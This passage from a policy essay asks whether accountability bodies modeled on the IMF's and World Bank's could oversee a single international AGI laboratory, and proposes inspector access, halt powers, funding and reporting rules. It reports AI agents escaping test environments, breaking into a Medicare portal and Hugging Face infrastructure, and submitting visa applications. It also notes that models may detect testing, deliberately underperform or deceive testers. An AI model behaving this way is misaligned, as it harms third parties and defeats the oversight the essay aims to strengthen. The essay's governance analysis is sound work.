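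Timing may explain part of the difference. The Fund improved the IEO's access years after the Greek loan, while the CAO's finding threatened a line of business the IFC was still in. Two hostile cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an accountability body is most at risk when its findings could still change what the organization does.

### Biases in the evidence

These patterns come from cases that became public, usually because something had gone badly wrong. Qinghai and Albania are only two of the Panel's 186 complaints. Collyns and Lamdany report in *The IEO's Second Decade* that the IEO completed 17 full evaluations in that decade, on subjects such as forecasts, statistics and social protection as well as the euro area loans.

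Follow-up looks better in the routine work than in the scandals. By September 2021, IMF staff had completed 79 of the 122 actions that management had promised in response to IEO evaluations, and 16 others were overdue by a year or more. These figures make follow-up look better than it was, because the Fund had dropped another 15 actions in early 2020 as duplicates or no longer a high priority. In the IEO's own history, Collyns and Lamdany also link its evaluations to larger budgets for work on fragile states, though they warn that such changes have many causes.

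Deterrence leaves even less evidence. A manager who drops a harmful project because the Panel might investigate it has no reason to write that down. Lall cites several studies suggesting that accountability mechanisms lead staff to follow their institutions' policies more closely, so the visible cases may understate what these bodies achieve.

Failures can also stay hidden. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, said that political motives had tainted *Doing Business*. He partly withdrew the accusation and resigned within two weeks. That July the World Bank (2018) said an independent audit had shown that all the ranking's staff "acted with integrity and professionalism". But staff had altered China's data nine months earlier. Romer had complained mainly about Chile, so the auditors may not have looked at China. If nobody had come forward in 2020, his accusation would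 probably still look like a false alarm.

Most evaluations of these bodies also come from people their governing boards chose. The World Bank's Board has commissioned three outside reviews of its evaluation office, in 2004, 2015 and 2022. The latest review's three-member panel included a former Board member and a former senior Bank official (Independent Review Panel, *External Review of the Independent Evaluation Group of the World Bank Group*, 2022).

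Such reviewers know the institution well and do criticize boards. The IMF's 2024 panel complained of weak commitment to the IEO's recommendations, and the World Bank's panel thought the Board committee that oversees evaluation changed members too often to hold anyone to their promises. But a board is unlikely to ask reviewers whether it should have less power. The World Bank's panel wanted the committee to "strengthen its capacity to steer" the evaluation system, and none of the panel's six main recommendations would have reduced the Board's authority over the evaluators.

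## Whether such a body could oversee a single international AI laboratory

Several researchers have proposed an international laboratory that many states would own and that alone could develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments founding a new international organization like this one could write strong oversight into its treaty before it had any managers or directors to object.

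The main argument for a single laboratory is that companies racing one another are tempted to cut corners on safety. Most proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost all the work people do. They describe in some detail how the laboratory would control its AI, but in much less detail who would investigate the laboratory.

### What the proposals provide

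*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium whose members would ban everyone else from training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would enforce the ban through cloud-computing companies and could refuse to export advanced chips to countries that did not comply. The consortium's own models would be under "constant oversight", and staff would abort training if a model showed dangerous abilities.

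Hausenloy and colleagues say little about oversight of the laboratory itself, as opposed to the laboratory's oversight of its AI. They mention in passing a monitoring agency that would ensure the use of the best safety techniques, and they suggest that an auditing mechanism similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency could complement the consortium. They do not explain what access either would have. The secrecy rules they propose could also keep evidence from an investigator. Scientists would work in separate compartments and sign nondisclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, with no stated exception for speaking to an inspector. The paper is short and leaves the detailed legal rules to others, so these omissions may not be deliberate.

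In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) promised that the same consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, with world leaders and experts determining which work was safe. This leaves open who would check what the laboratory told those leaders and experts.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a laboratory named GUARD. In the plan's first phase, countries would prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. In the second, new international institutions would lead to "an international AI oversight system that does not collapse over time". The plan's published summary does not specify whether this system would have authority over GUARD.

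Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most concrete of the newer plans and includes a draft treaty. The plan is based on Intelsat, through which governments jointly built a satellite network. Nine countries would found the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

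The draft treaty omits the second of these conditions. It also lets companies and individuals buy nonvoting shares from the 23 percent not reserved for founders or for countries that follow the rules. If private buyers took all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, giving it 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to make even the major decisions alone. The plan is openly a work in progress and this gap would be easy to close, but it shows how a safeguard in a proposal can be left out of the legal text.

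Forethought relies mainly on physical checks. The leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centers. Each founder would also hold a share of the model's encrypted weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this proved technically feasible. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but the other founders would need another way to learn that something had gone wrong inside it.

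The draft treaty provides for no inspector, auditor or complaints body. If members created one later by an ordinary vote, the United States could abolish it or cut its budget by the same kind of vote. The member governments supervising the laboratory would also share its profits, which would give them a financial interest in keeping it running.

Other plans put more of the checks outside the laboratory. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would pair a joint laboratory with a separate council, a monitoring agency and a means of settling disputes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends audits of models, security and governance, with a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone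 superintelligence, potentially for decades, which would also postpone the question of who should oversee a laboratory building it.

The most complete design for internal oversight is for a project run by one government. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagined the United States taking direct control of AGI development. She proposed a civilian board of technical experts that would have to approve training a larger model or using a new one internally. A special inspector general would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

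An international laboratory could copy much of this, but the American design depends on American law. Congress would give the board its authority, and existing statutes let inspectors general subpoena information and receive reports from whistleblowers. An international laboratory would have no legislature above it and would probably have immunity from national courts, as the World Bank and the UN largely do. The treaty creating it would have to grant these powers directly.

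### Current checks on AI developers

Companies developing advanced AI are only beginning to accept outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date.

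The AI labs' pledges to hire safety auditors are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will hire its own auditor, and the auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist. AI auditing is also a new profession. OpenAI has said it supports two California bills, one on standards for AI auditors and the other on independent safety assessments.

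OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The burden of proof falls on the developer, as it does on the designer of a nuclear reactor. This is better than waiting for a critic to find a fault, but a safety case's value depends on who judges the argument. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, an expert board would have to accept each case by a supermajority. She also warned in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time.

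Some of the recent incidents happened before any public release. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to European regulators. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

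Rules written for released products can miss such events. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and Europe. The framework applies only "in some cases" to models used inside the company.

The slowest disclosure concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released at a senator's request. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

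OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, and said its review had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. This was 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI's own staff had documented it. The message went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

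The American government has since demanded faster reporting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force took its first action in October, after a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

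### One incident on four calendars

The Medicare case suggests a realistic test of the existing types of accountability body. Suppose that on January 3, 2028, a model at the international laboratory gets out of its test environment and copies files from a hospital abroad. Management closes the security gap, calls the incident minor and continues training. The hospital learns of the incident on March 27, twelve weeks later, which is roughly the delay in the Medicare case.

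| Type of body | What starts its work | First findings | When the governing board would discuss them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel | The hospital's complaint on March 27, 2028 | January 2029 | Late February 2029 |
| Policy evaluation taking 18 months | The evaluators' choice of topic on March 27, 2028 | September 2029 | Autumn 2029 |
| Internal investigation | A report of misconduct on March 27, 2028 | February 2029 | Autumn 2029, in a yearly summary |
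| Annual external audit | The end of the financial year on December 31, 2028 | July 2029 | February 2030 |

The Panel's dates assume that management and the Panel each take their full 21 working days and that the board then authorizes an investigation immediately. They also assume that the investigation lasts 232 days, as in the Qinghai case, and that management takes six weeks to respond. The dates for the internal investigation assume that it takes 10.6 months, the recent average at OIOS. The audit dates follow the timetable of the UNOPS accounts for 2024.

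None of the four would produce findings within a year of the incident. An internal investigation could finish in November 2028, but only if a staff member reported the incident on the first day.

These dates are optimistic, because the limits on each body's mandate might keep the incident out of its reports. The Panel could not find a breach if the laboratory had followed its own policies. Evaluators who had to avoid current operations could never begin, because the laboratory would always be operating. An investigation might find no misconduct by employees, and an audit might find that the stolen files had no effect on the accounts.

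Management's description of the incident as minor could therefore go unchallenged for a long time. Under the Panel's procedure, the first document the board would receive after the complaint is management's own response, due on April 25.

The comparison is a little unfair, since existing bodies were not designed for emergencies and a careful account of causes takes months in any field. The delay still matters because of what a laboratory could do in the meantime. In the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the company's models attacked Hugging Face and the company paused a major training run. A report a year later would probably describe a model the laboratory had already replaced.

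Hastings-Woodhouse designed a much faster procedure for her American project. Any technical staff member who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run stopped through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the alarm in writing within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board within several more. The board could thus learn of the January 3 incident the same day.

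The US government has achieved such speed before. A system it set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

However, a fast channel helps only once somebody notices the problem. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, and only after a review. The laboratory would need people or software checking its records continuously and a procedure for passing on a warning within hours, and the slower investigation could follow.

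### Why a laboratory would be harder to oversee

The Inspection Panel's Albania case began with families who had seen the demolitions and kept photographs. A victim of an AI incident might not know anything had happened. Services Australia's specialists confirmed the weakness in their portal five days after OpenAI emailed, but they had not found it in the previous twelve weeks. Some possible harms would have no victim to complain until it was too late, for example if a model deceived the people testing it.

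Staff are the obvious substitute for outside complainants, but secrecy would make it harder for them to speak up. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would monitor its scientists' private lives and could bar them from working on similar projects after they left. If only one laboratory were permitted, a researcher who lost a job there would also lose a career in advanced AI. World Bank economists who kept quiet about *Doing Business* for fear of retaliation could at least have looked for work elsewhere.

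An investigator would also have nothing to compare the laboratory with. The World Bank's task force could compare the Inspection Panel with the complaints bodies of other development banks, and AI companies can be compared in the same way. Hastings-Woodhouse found, for example, that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time a measure of the computing power behind its models doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. If only one laboratory existed, nobody could tell whether its interval was unusually long. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, which would allow some comparison but make secrets harder to keep.

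The laboratory's AI systems might mislead an inspector. Researchers have found evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, and some could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Few people know enough about both AI and auditing to catch this, and the oversight body would have to compete with the laboratory to hire most of them.

The most serious difference is that some of the laboratory's mistakes would be permanent. The Bank could have compensated the Albanian families, though it did not, and the IMF can change its lending rules before the next crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of an AI more capable than people would be irreversible and likely catastrophic. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. But even if the risk is small, an accountability body that can only explain failures afterwards is poorly suited to guarding against a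 failure that nobody could correct.

### Why some of the work would be easier

A laboratory's computers can record what its models do in far more detail than a development bank can record what happens in a village. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach weeks later because it had kept records of the agent's work. By contrast, when the IMF's evaluators asked about Greece, nobody could find written records on some sensitive matters. Logs do not capture managers' informal conversations, but they would record a large part of the evidence automatically.

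The body would also have few places to watch. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single secure facility. Forethought would spread the data centers among the founding countries, with half of the capacity in the United States. Even that would cover much less territory than the Bank's projects, and large numbers of advanced chips are hard to hide.

A true monopoly would also remove one excuse for taking risks. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A laboratory with no competitors could not make that argument, although it might still cite competition from a country outside the treaty.

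Finally, the founders could write the overseers' mandate from scratch. The largest members would still do much of the writing, though, and in Forethought's plan a small group would agree on the terms before inviting everyone else. Other states would have their best chance to ask for strong oversight at the founding, because the laboratory would still need their chips, money and signatures.

### Standing access

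Inspectors should have permanent offices at the laboratory and direct access to its logs, test results and staff, without having to request each document. The IMF's evaluators waited more than a year for some papers on Greece, which would be too long at an AI laboratory. The laboratory's computers could automatically copy their logs to an archive that only the inspectors controlled. This would prevent management from choosing which records to hand over, or from handing over the wrong version by mistake, as the Bank's staff may have done in Albania.

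Security officials would object that every inspector is another person who could steal the technology. The objection is serious because a stolen model could be as dangerous as a badly tested one, and some member governments would be tempted to place spies among the inspectors. Hausenloy and colleagues want strict compartments inside the laboratory for this reason.

Inspectors could test a model inside the building, on the laboratory's own machines, without ever holding a copy of the weights. They should pass the same background checks as the scientists. The treaty should not leave those checks to management or the host government alone, because either could deny clearance to an inspector it disliked. A committee drawn from several member states could decide on clearances within a fixed time and give written reasons for any refusal.

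Access to staff would also require an exception to the secrecy agreements, so that nobody could go to prison for answering an inspector's questions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel for technical disagreements modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each case. A representative could speak for the employee to keep them anonymous. Employees could then act much like the Inspection Panel's complainants, with the advantage of understanding the technology.

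### Power to halt work

None of the existing bodies can stop a payment. Likewise, a laboratory inspector without the power to stop a training run could only warn the people who had decided to start it. Stopping a run is technically simple, and the Board's hold on the Qinghai money showed how useful a pause can be.

Giving inspectors this power carries two risks. A government that wanted to slow the project could persuade an inspector to invent a danger, and each halt might waste a great deal of expensive computing time. The power could also compromise the inspectors' independence. If they approve a training run and it goes wrong, they will have to investigate a decision they shared, and they may be reluctant to find fault.

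The second risk suggests that inspectors should be able to stop work but never approve it. A technical board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would decide on approval by accepting or rejecting each safety case.

A time limit would deal with much of the first risk. Hastings-Woodhouse recognized the danger of sabotage and proposed requiring senior staff to approve any pause longer than an hour. An hour is probably too short for an inspector to examine a complicated failure, and the senior staff might be the people under investigation. A halt of three days would be long enough to collect evidence and call a meeting of the governing board. False alarms would still cost money, but the laboratory could limit that cost by saving its work regularly and resuming from the last saved point.

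The rule for resuming matters more than the length of the halt. Under Forethought's draft treaty, restarting a training run would probably count as an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone an hour after the inspectors had stopped the run. The treaty should require both a two-thirds vote and the support of most founding members to resume work against the inspectors' advice. A powerful state could still get a run restarted, but it would have to persuade others.

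With Forethought's kill switches, a prime minister could turn off a data center but would have no independent information about when to do so. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* worried that a developer holding the switch would be slow to use it because the developer would lose so much by stopping. Inspectors would have the information needed to decide and would not bear the developer's losses.

The plans also conflict technically. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centers cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote switch, so even the President would have to send the order to somebody on site. Inspectors already working there could act directly.

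### Funding fixed in advance

Benon Sevan could block the oil-for-food auditors' work by refusing to pay for it, and late dues have since left OIOS short of investigators. The laboratory's founders could prevent both problems by requiring it to transfer a set share of its spending to the inspectors before it bought chips or hired staff. The inspectors would then have enough money to examine any model the laboratory could afford to train.

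An office with a guaranteed income may grow lazy or spend the money badly. If that income were a percentage of the laboratory's budget, it could also be absurdly large. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The IMF's evaluation office has received about 0.5 percent of the Fund's budget. The same share of $1 trillion would be $5 billion, nearly 200 times the combined budget of the World Bank Group's three complaints bodies.

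The inspectors' budget needs a better formula to avoid these problems. The treaty could set a minimum and a maximum, fix the amount for five years at a time, and let changes take effect only in the next period, so that no government could use the budget to punish the inspectors for a particular report. An outside auditor could examine the inspectors' spending.

The body would have more trouble finding qualified staff than funding. A ban on later jobs at the laboratory, like the one for the head of the World Bank Group's new complaints body, would make sense for inspectors too. But because the laboratory would be the only employer in the field, a young expert who spent a few years inspecting advanced AI would give up the chance of a career building it.

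The founders could apply a permanent ban only to the most senior inspectors and a ban of several years to the rest, and use part of the guaranteed budget to pay them well. To get inspectors who understand what they see, the founders would probably have to accept some loss of independence among the junior ones.

### Appointment by states outside the dominant group

A state with 52 percent of the votes should not also choose the chief inspector. The treaty could let members outside the group with the most shares choose the inspector, who would serve a single long term and could be removed only for cause. In Forethought's plan, those members would be the eight smaller founders and the countries that joined later.

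The best argument against letting the smaller states choose the inspector is that, at existing bodies, findings that threatened important interests seldom had much effect without a major shareholder's support. The dominant state might ignore an inspector it had not chosen, or refuse to join the laboratory. The smaller states might also choose badly. Many of them would depend on the dominant state for chips or defense and might pick whomever it preferred, while a rival government might push for someone hostile to the whole project.

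A mixed appointment procedure would meet part of this objection. The body that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities has up to five members, no more than three of them from one political party, and the US National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The laboratory could have five chief inspectors, at most two of them nominated by the state with the largest share, with an independent scientific body preparing the list of candidates. That state would then have people it trusted inside the inspectorate and less reason to dismiss the inspectors' reports as foreign interference, though the other three inspectors could still outvote its nominees.

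Independent appointment makes it more likely that somebody writes a report that a powerful government dislikes, and other members can then use the report when they vote on whether to resume work. No appointment rule can force that government to act on the report. Independent appointment would achieve much less without the two-thirds rule for resuming work.

### A duty to report to all members

The laboratory's managers, like the IMF's in the euro area crisis, would be tempted to tell the most important members first and the rest later. The treaty should therefore require the inspectors to send their reports to every member government at the same time, without going through management.

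The more governments receive a report, the more likely it is to leak, as the Panel's report on Qinghai did. A report on the AI laboratory could contain instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers or details of a model's most dangerous abilities. A strict duty to share reports might also lead the inspectors to write less, since they would know how many people would read their work.

The inspectors could deal with this by separating the warning from the technical details. Within a day, every member would learn that an incident had happened, how serious the inspectors thought it was and whether work had stopped. Officials with security clearance could read the details in a guarded room at the laboratory. The inspectors would decide what to leave out of the wider version, because managers with that power could remove embarrassing material as well as dangerous material. Under a comparable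 rule, American inspectors general's regular reports to Congress become public within 60 days, except for parts whose release might threaten national security.

Even this would leave out the hospital in the earlier example if its country had not joined the treaty. The duty to report should extend to anyone whose systems the laboratory's models have entered, and the inspectors should have to reach a named official and get a reply. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an inbox that the agency's security team checked once a day.
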